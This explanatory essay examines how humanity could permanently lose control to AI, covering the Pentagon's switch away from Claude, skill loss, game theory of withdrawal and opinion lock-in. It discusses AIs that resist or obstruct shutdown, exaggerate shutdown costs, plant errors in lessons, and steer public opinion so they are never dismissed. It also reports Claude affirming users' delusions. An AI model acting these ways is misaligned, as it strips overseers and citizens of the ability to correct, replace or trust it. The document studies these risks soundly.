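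On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven, a Palantir system that sorts and analyses intelligence, had switched months earlier. The Pentagon finished more than a month late, according to *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Palantir's chief technology officer said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), though as a contractor Palantir has an interest in saying so.

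The Pentagon only exchanged one AI for others, though seven months still seems fast for a system so widely used. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American. Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Having several suppliers made it fairly easy to drop one.

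Giving up AI altogether would have been much harder, and the Pentagon was moving in the opposite direction. One official told Vincent that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems, where the AI tools could not run agents or work inside an email inbox. That is one person's estimate, but even a much smaller difference would make an organisation reluctant to return to weaker AI, let alone to none. A government could change its AI supplier every year and still be no more able to run the country without AI.

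### AIs that would let people switch them off

A 2025 online post asks how humans could lose control permanently even if developers knew how to build AIs that shut down when asked and didn't try to prevent it. It describes eight pathways:

1. A few people end up with all the authority over automated organisations, for example because a dictator no longer needs soldiers or workers.
2. The people in charge give up the off switch voluntarily, perhaps from moral conviction, affection for the AIs, or fear that someone else will misuse it.
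3. Competition leads some developers to build AIs that seek power anyway, or favours AIs that happen to get in the way of their own shutdown.
4. Laws give AIs rights that protect them from shutdown.
5. AIs come to dominate culture, which then shifts towards leaving them in charge.
6. Shutdown becomes too costly.
7. Organisations that use their veto over AI lose to those that don't.
8. People never coordinate well enough to escape these pressures.

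According to the post, several of these would probably operate together. For instance, high shutdown costs would give some people reasons to keep those costs high. Those who profit from the AI systems might lobby for laws that deepen dependence, and might keep defending the arrangement after it stopped benefiting them. A few self-protective AIs, or people with a stake in the present system, could also exaggerate the dangers of a shutdown, and nobody could check their estimates without trying one. In the numerical example, if people believed the cost was double its true size, switching the systems off would not look worthwhile even in the first year.

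Competition could make a veto over AI useless. If a company's owners switch off its AI and put human managers in charge, rivals that keep their AIs running will probably overtake it. The company could lose customers even if it only pauses the AI to correct its aims. Owners therefore either never use their veto or go out of business because companies without one outcompete them.

The threat of shutdown can improve an AI's behavior only if the AI minds being switched off. A president can get a legislature to change a bill by threatening to veto it, but only because the legislators mind the veto. An AI that is truly indifferent to shutdown is safer to switch off, but it has no reason to behave better to avoid it. Owners would do better to keep a rival AI ready, as the Pentagon could with other companies' models. They could then stop using one AI without falling far behind, although they would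 still depend on AI.

Laws could make dependence harder to undo. A parliament worried about the welfare of AIs might forbid people to shut them down without good cause. Developers would then design new models to comply, and AIs trained to follow the law might stop accepting shutdown as soon as the law changed. Rights to own property, vote or hold office would give AIs more protection. If the law also allowed companies to operate without human owners or directors, no person would have even nominal authority to stop those companies.

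A later parliament could usually repeal such laws, but some constitutions, such as Germany's, put certain principles beyond amendment. Giving AIs the vote could have a similar effect. In a country with 50 million human voters, where amending the constitution requires a two-thirds majority in a referendum, more than 25 million AI voters could block any amendment, even one that every human supported. The post adds that repeal might come too late, because nobody might be able to switch the AIs off by then.

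However, a law could forbid anyone to delete an AI and still let voters remove it from office, just as they can dismiss a minister without harming her. People could also pause an AI without destroying it, by storing it and restarting it later. Legal protection would keep AIs in power only if lawmakers also gave them a right to govern, either deliberately or through careless drafting.

### Why countries might have to withdraw together

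A country that switched off its AIs alone would suffer all the resulting losses and then face neighbours that still had theirs. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a modern military without AI would be outmatched, so governments would feel forced to keep using AI.

Imagine two rival countries. Withdrawing costs each of them 5. Each gains 10 if both withdraw, but neither gains this if only one does, because the AIs in the other country could still dominate both. A country that withdraws alone also loses 8 to its stronger rival, and the rival gains 6. The first country's results are:

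| | Rival withdraws | Rival keeps its AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | +5 | −13 |
| Keep the AIs | +6 | 0 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by keeping its AIs, whatever the other does, so both keep them and each gets a payoff of 0 instead of the 5 it would get if both switched them off.

If a country gained only 3 by keeping its AIs while its rival withdrew, each would prefer to withdraw if it was sure the other would too. Reliable inspections might then be enough to get both to withdraw. The gain could well be that small, because AIs would control the winning country and its people might get little from the victory. But its leaders might not realise this, or might think they were still in charge.

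Countries could also withdraw their AI systems in stages, as they have done with nuclear weapons. If each removed a tenth at a time and checked that the other had done the same before continuing, a country that cheated would gain much less and would lose the benefits of the remaining stages. Inspectors could watch large data centres but would find it harder to confirm that nobody had kept a copy of the software. The 2025 post also points out that AIs would probably conduct the negotiations, with attitudes to risk and bargaining that developers had mostly fixed during initial training.

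The post does not count disempowerment as permanent as long as countries could still agree to use their off switches, but by the definition used here, it would be permanent if they never did.

### Whether dependence would only delay recovery

Societies have replaced infrastructure that they could not do without, sometimes quickly. Nuclear reactors generated more than a quarter of Japan's electricity in 2010. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the country shut them down one by one, and by May 2012 none was running. Japan got through by saving electricity and burning more imported gas and oil, which was expensive. It could do so because it already had other power stations. As a broader reason for hope, Sienicki and Sienicki mention that aviation, medicine and finance all developed standards and institutions to manage their hazards. They add that this record shows improvement is possible,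 but not that it would come in time.

People leaving AI rule would need something else to do the AIs' work, just as Britain needed other sources of electricity when it gave up coal and Japan did when it shut its reactors. If the AIs were only about as capable as people, human workers could do most of the work, though more slowly and at greater cost. If AIs had made everyone ten times richer than today, running the economy without them might mean returning to roughly today's standard of living. People used to more would find that a terrible loss, but they could survive it unless the population had grown beyond what a human-run economy could feed.

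The cost of switching the AIs off also can't grow forever, because once they run nearly everything, there is little left to hand over to them. In the numerical example, suppose the cost stops growing after 15 years, at 77 units, while the harm keeps rising by 10% a year. The harm overtakes the cost after about 21 years, and switching off becomes worthwhile again. But the harm might stop growing too, since people who have lost all their influence can't lose any more. If it stopped growing at the same time as the cost, it would stay at about 42 units, and switching off would never become worthwhile again.

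Cooperative AIs could make the change much easier by training people, stockpiling food and spare parts, and keeping each service running until a human team was ready to take over. But AIs that did all this on request would already be largely under human control. Dependence is more dangerous if the AIs obey an order to stop but otherwise follow their own plans. People could then only leave everything as it was or shut the AIs down and face a sudden collapse. Gradual withdrawal would require the AIs to cooperate for years, which is much more than accepting shutdown.

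Withdrawing from AI-run systems also requires people to stick to their decision. If there were a 5% chance each year that a government would abandon the programme, a ten-year withdrawal would have about a 60% chance of being completed, and a thirty-year withdrawal about 21%. A society that attempted a thirty-year withdrawal once a century would need nearly five attempts on average, so dependence might last for five centuries without being permanent. This assumes that later generations would be as able to attempt a withdrawal as the first, but by then there might be nobody alive who had run a power grid or a hospital without AI.

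## Whether lost human expertise can be recovered

If AIs took over a country's power grid in 2040 and nobody trained as a grid controller after that, the youngest human controllers would reach retirement age around 2080. Until then, people who wanted to run the grid again could ask these controllers for help. By 2110 nearly all of them would be dead, and what remained of their knowledge would be in manuals, recordings and the AIs.

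A controller who hasn't run a power grid for ten years has lost some skill, but may need only some practice to regain it. A profession also relies on tacit knowledge, which its members pick up by working together and have never written down, and on institutions such as apprenticeships and university departments, which turn beginners into experts. If a country has lost all its experts, it has nobody to supervise the practice needed to regain their skills.

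### What happens to one person's skill

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which began using an AI detector on some days but not others in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the detector arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

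Lost skill may not explain the whole drop in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more rushed, or their new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with the detector on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less often than they had without it a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance.

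In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI to detect polyps. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI, because the Norwegians had stopped when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But the Norwegian data don't rule out a modest lasting loss. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) found direct evidence of deskilling only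 in the Polish study.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. They still handled the controls fairly well without the autopilot, although few practised flying with all the aids off. They had more trouble with mental tasks that they normally leave to the flight computer. Seven of the 16 misjudged where to break off a landing by two nautical miles or more, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one completed the navigation exercise without a significant error. When the researchers made every airspeed reading false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off.

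These pilots hadn't taken the same test earlier in their careers, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. But Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment with the same pattern. Pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Their handling of the controls held up, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position got significantly worse. Similar losses would make it harder to take back a power grid, because controllers spend most of their time keeping track of a complicated system and working out what has gone wrong.

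People can also fail to acquire a skill at all. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students access to GPT-4 during maths practice. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in three grade levels, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Students with an ordinary chat interface got 48% better grades in practice, but once they lost access, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version with safeguards for learning raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

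Much shorter exposure can have a similar effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments in which 1,222 people solved arithmetic or reading problems. Those who used AI for 10 to 15 minutes then did worse without it, and gave up more often, than those who had worked without it from the start. The way people use AI seems to matter. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), later performance depended more on how much people had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

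None of these studies followed people for years to see whether a lost skill came back. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the loss of a skill someone once had as the easiest problem to fix in principle, because the person only has to start practising again. Armies already spend money on skills they hope never to use, and MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how long skills last, notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks that may never come up in anyone's career.

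### A model of near-irreversible loss

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that a society could lose its abilities almost for good. In their model, H is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI. Capability changes over time as follows:

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

The first part is learning, which is fastest when people already know something, still have something to learn, and do much of the work themselves. The small number e, which the paper sets at 0.01, lets people start learning again from nothing. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. In a second equation, delegation grows when AI is more capable than people, and grows faster when others are delegating too.

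The researchers simulated 100 people over 200 time steps and varied the AI's capability, where 1 means as good as a human expert.

| AI capability | Human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

In Park and colleagues' model, human capability falls most steeply when AI capability is around 0.85. They used four exam-style tests to place GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in April 2025. On that scale, AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. But exams can overstate how well AI does real work, and the threshold comes from the model. The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8, and delegation becomes attractive when the AI is better than they are, so a different starting point might well move the threshold. Park and colleagues acknowledge that existing evidence supports their rates of forgetting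 but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

They also fitted the model to school maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit is good for a model with only three adjustable numbers. However, the average score across wealthy countries fell by only 5.6% in that time, far too little to show whether a collapse lies ahead. The pandemic and changes to school curricula may also have contributed to the fall.

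Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their supplement puts the time from zero to half capability at about 2,000 time units when a is 0.05. Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop delegating altogether, D is zero and the forgetting term disappears. Solving what is left gives the time to reach a capability of H:

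t = [ln((H + e)/(1 − H)) − ln(e)] / [a(1 + e)]

For H = 0.5 and e = 0.01, this comes to about 4.6/a, or 92 time units. The figure of 2,000 is 1/(a × e), or 100/a, which assumes that people keep learning at their initial rate. In the equation, though, people learn faster as they learn more. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which the equation yields if people start with 1% of full capability instead of none.

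Even if e were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the loss would still be reversible. Reaching half capability would take about 13.8/a, only three times as long.

How long this is in years depends on a. Children start with no maths, and many are fairly good at it ten years later. If ten years of school bring them to half of full capability, a must be about 0.46 a year. The fit to the maths scores gives only 0.013 a year, at which reaching half capability would take about 350 years, so "centuries" could be right. But this lower value comes from small changes in national averages, and is weak evidence of how fast beginners learn from a good teacher.

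In this model, the loss lasts mainly because people keep delegating. With the paper's baseline values (a = 0.05 and b = 0.03), human capability settles at about 75% if people permanently delegate 30% of the work, 41% if they delegate half, and only 2% if they delegate 70%. People would also be tempted to return to AI before they had relearned much. Suppose human capability has fallen to zero, the AI's capability is 0.9, and people cut delegation to a tenth of their work but then choose freely. Under the second equation, delegation returns to nine tenths in about seven time units, but people would need more than ninety to regain half their capability.

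Compulsory practice helps in the simulation, which gives more optimistic results than the equations because some people delegate little and keep their skills. At an AI capability of 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises final human capability from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper describes this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still have less than a third of full competence. Unreliable AI also helps. Final human capability is 0.13 if the AI never fails and 0.35 if it is unavailable a quarter of the time.

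So lost skill could prolong AI rule, because people would have to sustain an effort to end it for longer. If relearning lengthened the thirty-year withdrawal in the earlier example to sixty years, the chance of completing it would fall from about 21% to under 5%. With one attempt each century, people would need about 22 attempts on average, which would take more than two thousand years.

### Knowledge that professions lost and rebuilt

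The model combines everything people know into a single number, so a country with a hundred elderly engineers can't be told apart from one with only their textbooks. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that this difference matters even for nuclear weapons. Designers rely on judgment they develop over years of working with experienced colleagues, and they can't write all of it down. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that if design work stopped and the last designers died without successors, the weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented.

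"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" argues that the ability to build nuclear weapons could be lost if designers stopped passing on their skills, but that people could invent the weapons again. Countries that built the bomb after the United States had to redo much of the work, even when they had help. The Soviet Union had design information from spies and still took about four years after the war. British scientists had worked on the American bomb, but Britain took more than five years to get from its 1947 decision to build one to its first test. Both countries took longer than the American wartime project but succeeded within a decade.

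The United States once lost the knowledge needed to make a material in its nuclear warheads. Until 1989, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made the classified material, known as Fogbank. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant, but the material they made didn't work properly at first. They eventually discovered that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the finished product needed, and that modern purification was removing it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes from them would have left it out.

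Production of Fogbank resumed around 2008, after years of delay and tens of millions of dollars in spending. But Fogbank was only one material, and the United States had many chemists and laboratories and a government determined to make it. People leaving AI rule might have to recover thousands of processes at once, each dependent on others they had also forgotten.

Some knowledge has stayed lost for much longer. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and only a few thousand people lived there when Europeans arrived. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate a lot of fish, but stopped doing both several thousand years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that the population was too small to maintain its most difficult skills.

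In Henrich's model, members of each generation try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or insight, and this happens more often in a larger group. Average skill changes each generation by −c + s(0.58 + ln N), where N is the number of learners, c is how far a typical copy falls short, and s is how much the copies vary. If c is nine times s, average skill rises in a population of more than about 4,500 and falls in a smaller one. For a harder skill, with c ten times s, the threshold is about 12,000.

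Critics dispute this explanation. Some think the Tasmanians gave up fishing because getting other food was a better use of their time, and others think differences in environment explain toolkits better than population size does. If Henrich is right, though, whether a skill survives depends on how many people practise it and learn it from one another. Under AI rule, eight billion people could be alive but only 500 know how to run a refinery, and that skill could be lost as easily as if those 500 were the whole population of an island. The Tasmanians also couldn't visit anyone who still had the skills they had lost. People under a worldwide AI regime would be in the same position if no human-run country was left.

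Written records help, but they don't guarantee recovery. Vitruvius described how the Romans made concrete, and copies of his book survived the fall of the western empire. Yet builders in western Europe put up few large concrete structures for more than a thousand years afterward. Few rulers had the money, the workforce or the need, which probably mattered more than any difficulty in following the recipe. A society that lives comfortably on the work of AIs might have just as little need to learn how to run a refinery.

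### Training that stops before the jobs do

People can stop learning a job while humans still do it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment." If students and employers expect AI to take over an occupation, they have less reason to spend years and money on training people for it. Fewer people can then do the work, which strengthens the case for using AI. Suppose a degree costs $200,000 in fees and lost wages and raises a graduate's income by $20,000 a year. Ignoring interest, it pays for itself in ten years. A student who expects AI to do the job in eight years has a financial reason to skip the degree, even if no company has yet replaced anyone.

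Programming and mathematics are likely places for disinvestment in human expertise to start, because AI is already very good at both. Experienced mathematicians can't pass on what they know if the people they would have taught choose other careers. A society could get by with few programmers or mathematicians, but they are among the people it would most need to keep control of its AIs, whether by checking what the AIs were doing or by building simpler systems to replace them.

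A fall in training takes a long time to show up in the workforce. If people work for 40 years, about one in 40 retires each year. Halving the number of recruits would shrink a profession by only 1.25% a year, so after ten years it would still have seven eighths of its members. If recruitment stopped completely, a quarter would be gone after ten years and everyone after forty. The training colleges would have closed long before then, because they depend on new students, whose numbers would fall immediately.

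The same arithmetic makes a small reserve of experts very valuable. If each expert can train two newcomers every five years, and the newcomers can then teach too, the number of experts triples every five years. A hundred experts would become 24,300 in 25 years, ignoring retirements. Keeping a hundred people in practice in each of a thousand essential occupations would take only 100,000 people, fewer than many large companies employ. Each group would have to include trainees, do real work and replace its members as they retired. It would also have to keep its funding through decades when it seemed unnecessary.

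### Whether records and AI tutors would speed relearning

People relearning a trade under AI rule would have a great advantage over the engineers who rebuilt Fogbank, because the AIs could still do the work. The Fogbank engineers could not consult all of the Oak Ridge plant's retired staff, whereas a human-level AI could answer questions at any hour, watch beginners make mistakes and teach a million people at once.

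Research on AI tutors offers some support for this. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no hints. Only those with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those with none, though the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with an AI detector later did better colonoscopies. The evidence is less encouraging where AI could do the task for the learner. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that assistants that hold back answers can prevent losses but have not yet been shown to work better than practising without AI.

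These lessons covered maths and finding polyps. Nobody has tested whether AI can teach the judgment of an experienced grid controller, which people usually develop by being responsible for a real grid. An AI might be no better at explaining its judgment than the Oak Ridge workers were at explaining theirs. But it could show people what it does thousands of times, and they might learn what neither they nor the AI can put into words.

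People might also be unable to use the AIs' methods. If AIs spent fifty years redesigning the power grid for themselves to run, it might have no control rooms and need millions of adjustments a second. People would then have to build a simpler grid that humans could run, which would take engineering as well as training. Old manuals might help, but they would describe equipment that no factory still made.

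How much this helps depends on who controls the tutors and the records. AIs willing to hand over their work would have good reason to teach well, and lost expertise might then delay recovery by only a few decades. A regime that wanted to stay in power could teach people history and music but not how to start a power station without its permission. It could also put subtle errors in the lessons. If one instruction in fifty were false, a hundred-step procedure would contain two errors on average, and learners might blame themselves when it failed.

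People could protect themselves by keeping paper records and by testing what they learned on their own equipment. A town that ran a small power station for a year without AI would know that its operators could do the job, whatever their tutors had told them. Those operators could then teach the next town. But a regime could easily spot a power station, and if it refused to let people run one, it would be using force to keep them from recovering their skills.

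## Disempowerment that people accept or do not notice

People could live under AI rule for centuries without trying to end it, because they either approved of it or didn't know about it. An AI regime would not need to keep people out of power stations, for example, if nobody wanted to run one.

People could lose control to AI and accept it, or they could fail to notice. In one country in 2150, children might learn at school that AI systems took over the government eighty years earlier. Most adults there think this has gone well and would vote against bringing back human ministers. In another country, most citizens might believe they govern themselves because they still elect a parliament every four years. But its members pass laws that AI advisers have drafted, and when voters want something the advisers oppose, officials always find a reason why it can't be done.

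In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, described something close to an unnoticed loss of control. He expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI. Voters may feel better represented at first, because politicians with AI advisers will be more effective. Later, voters will elect candidates who promise to keep humans in charge, but competition with other countries will prevent the winners from keeping that promise. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

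### Why neither kind of loss needs force

In an earlier example, humans had a 1% chance of regaining control each year, partly because there was only a 20% chance that enough of them wanted it. If that 20% falls to 0.1%, the yearly chance of regaining control falls to 0.005%, and half of such losses would last about 14,000 years or more. Even if taking back control required no sacrifice and always worked, half would last about 700 years or more.

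Disempowerment that people accept or don't notice can also sustain itself. People who are content with AI control, or unaware of it, have little reason to found opposition parties or pay to train human grid controllers, so their children grow up with fewer people who argue for human government and fewer who could run it.

People who had lost their influence to AI might not easily discover it, even if they looked. Suppose voters and their AI advisers agree on 95 issues out of 100, and the advisers get their way on the other five. Voters get what they want 95% of the time, which would look like a healthy democracy. They would have to look at only the five disagreements to discover that they had no influence. If the advisers also shaped public opinion, there might be no disagreements to look at.

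Information is more likely to undo a loss of control that people have not noticed than one they have accepted. A leaked record of how laws are really made could cause uproar in the country with the parliament, but people in the other country would learn nothing new from it. They would be more likely to change their minds if the AIs began to govern badly.

### Whether people who approve have lost anything

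People who have lost the ability to influence events are disempowered even if they approve of the loss. But people who choose to leave decisions to AI, and could take them back, still have that ability.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to illustrate *adaptive preferences*, which adjust to what is available without the person realising it. Elster contrasts this with deliberately learning to like what one has. He also argues that if people were free not to do something, necessity can't have shaped their desire to do it. On this view, approval of AI rule means much more if people could end it. A 90% approval rating from people with no alternative might only show that they had adjusted to it.

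Philip Pettit, another philosopher, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave whose master never gives him an unwelcome order is still dominated, because he can do as he likes only while the master allows it. An AI regime that granted people's every wish would dominate them in the same way if it could stop whenever it chose. Pettit thinks people must always be able to contest power effectively, even if they consented to it at the outset.

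Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away little of a slave's freedom. They may be right about freedom, but a slave with a kind master still has no say in how the master runs the estate.

To distinguish delegation from disempowerment, it helps to ask whether people know what powers the AIs have, whether they formed their opinion independently of the AIs, and whether they can withdraw their consent.

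| Situation | Informed? | Independent? | Revocable? | Have people lost control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters delegate to AI and can dismiss it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| People are content under AIs they can't remove | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Voters believe a powerless parliament governs | No | No | No | Yes |
| Voters can dismiss the AI, but it shapes their opinions | Yes | No | Only formally | Probably |

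The last and hardest case is an AI that would obey a vote to dismiss it but also runs the schools and the news. Whenever support for human government rises above 30%, the AI changes what people see until support falls again. People could vote the AI out, but it makes sure that a majority never wants to. If support stayed low only because the AI governed well, people would still be in control. The two situations differ in whether the AI would act to stop people from changing their minds.

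Everyone gets some of their values from parents and teachers, so independence can't require freedom from all influence. A more practical test is whether people who learn from sources the AIs don't control reach the same opinion. A country could let one province govern itself for ten years, then ask people there and in the rest of the country which arrangement they preferred. To test whether consent can be withdrawn, it could order an AI out of office for a month and see whether it left and whether people could cope without it. It could also make the AI's authority lapse every twenty years unless voters renewed it, so that each generation had to consent for itself.

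### How AI could change what people believe and want

If AIs wrote most books, news and films, they could influence what people think of AI rule without anyone planning it. Duvenaud describes a scenario in which a family lives in luxury on an acre of land, and the rest of society comes to see this as "criminally decadent" because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving. People raised in that culture might agree, and feel guilty about asking for more land or more power.

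AI might also strengthen beliefs that people already hold. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who each gather evidence about some quantity and also consult an AI. The AI bases its answer on the users' opinions, but each user treats the AI as an independent source. Users therefore mistake their own repeated views for confirmation and become more confident. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

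Suppose there are n users, the AI gives each user's opinion a weight of a, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of b. A weight of 1 means treating the opinion as being as trustworthy as one's own. If n × a × b is greater than 1, the repeated opinions build up exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of something false. If the product is less than 1, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 users, the error becomes permanent if both weights are even slightly above 0.1.

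That threshold looks very low, but it depends on the AI giving each user the same weight however many there are. If the AI instead treated all its users together as one source, no more reliable than a single person, a would be 1/n and the product would equal b. False beliefs would then take over only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking could also counter the feedback loop.

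Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with 100 simulated people, played by a small language model, who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about controversial topics. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. They also analysed about 838,000 real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When they followed individual heavy users, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards less diversity, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and aren't sure what caused the drops.

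The data cover one year and show what people talked about, so they don't show that people can no longer change their minds. But under AI rule, a belief such as "human government was always worse" would be unusually hard to correct once nobody alive had seen a human government.

### Populations designed to approve

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that a dictatorship with advanced AI might not need surveillance. He thinks a regime whose citizens are designed to endorse it is much more likely than the dystopia people usually imagine, whose citizens secretly hate it. Most of the population would probably be AIs, whose makers could choose their preferences. With enough technology, parents or rulers could also choose the preferences of human children.

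People might also change their own preferences. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who chooses to have unshakeable faith, or a party loyalist who makes their loyalty irreversible. Such changes could last because someone who wants to obey a teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has no reason to undo the change.

An AI regime without superintelligence could use only some of these methods. Schools, entertainment and personal advice already influence people, and AIs of human ability could provide all of them cheaply. Choosing exactly what a child will want, or rewriting an adult's beliefs, would take neuroscience far beyond today's. Human-level AIs might eventually develop it, but until then they would have to persuade each generation by ordinary means, which sometimes fail.

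Designing AI citizens would be easier, though the regime would have to solve enough of the alignment problem to give them the values it wanted. This could hide humans' unhappiness with AI rule without reducing it. In a world of 8 billion dissatisfied humans and 80 billion satisfied AIs, a poll of everyone would show 91% approval, so finding out whether humans had accepted their loss of control would require counting their answers separately.

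### What people do with chatbots now

The best evidence on whether people notice when AI leads them astray comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They counted someone as disempowered in a situation if that person had false beliefs about it, made value judgments that weren't really their own, or acted against their values. Since the researchers could rarely see what people valued, they mostly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to disempower someone.

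Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about being under surveillance. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner. Others addressed it as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

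In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that someone had adopted a false belief, and most of these people went on believing it. In 0.018%, there were signs that someone had acted against their own values. Many who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

Among conversations that users had rated, the researchers found that those in which people had adopted false beliefs got a higher share of positive ratings than average, while those in which people had acted against their values got a much lower share. People seem to dislike being led astray when they notice it, but may be pleased when they don't. A company that trained its AI to maximise approval could therefore make unnoticed harm more common. However, the researchers also tested one of Anthropic's standard preference models, which predict the answers people would prefer. Using it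 to select answers to 360 artificial prompts did not clearly increase or reduce disempowering answers.

These users usually asked Claude to confirm a suspicion they already had, and it agreed too readily. It rarely steered them on its own initiative. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell how many people later changed their minds. They also note that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself, nor is losing a skill such as navigating by the stars. Millions of people could rely on bad advice about their relationships while humanity kept full control of its governments. The study's main relevance to permanent disempowerment is that people's satisfaction doesn't reliably indicate whether they are being disempowered.

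### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people already favour letting AI take charge. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) distinguishes successionists, who would accept the end of humanity if something better replaced it, from "handoverists", who want people to survive but would entrust the future to AI. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and asks where most of humanity would get to consent.

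The heads of the leading AI companies took up the argument in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also listed past remarks by Amodei that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Supporters of handing over decisions argue that if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, people should drive much less.

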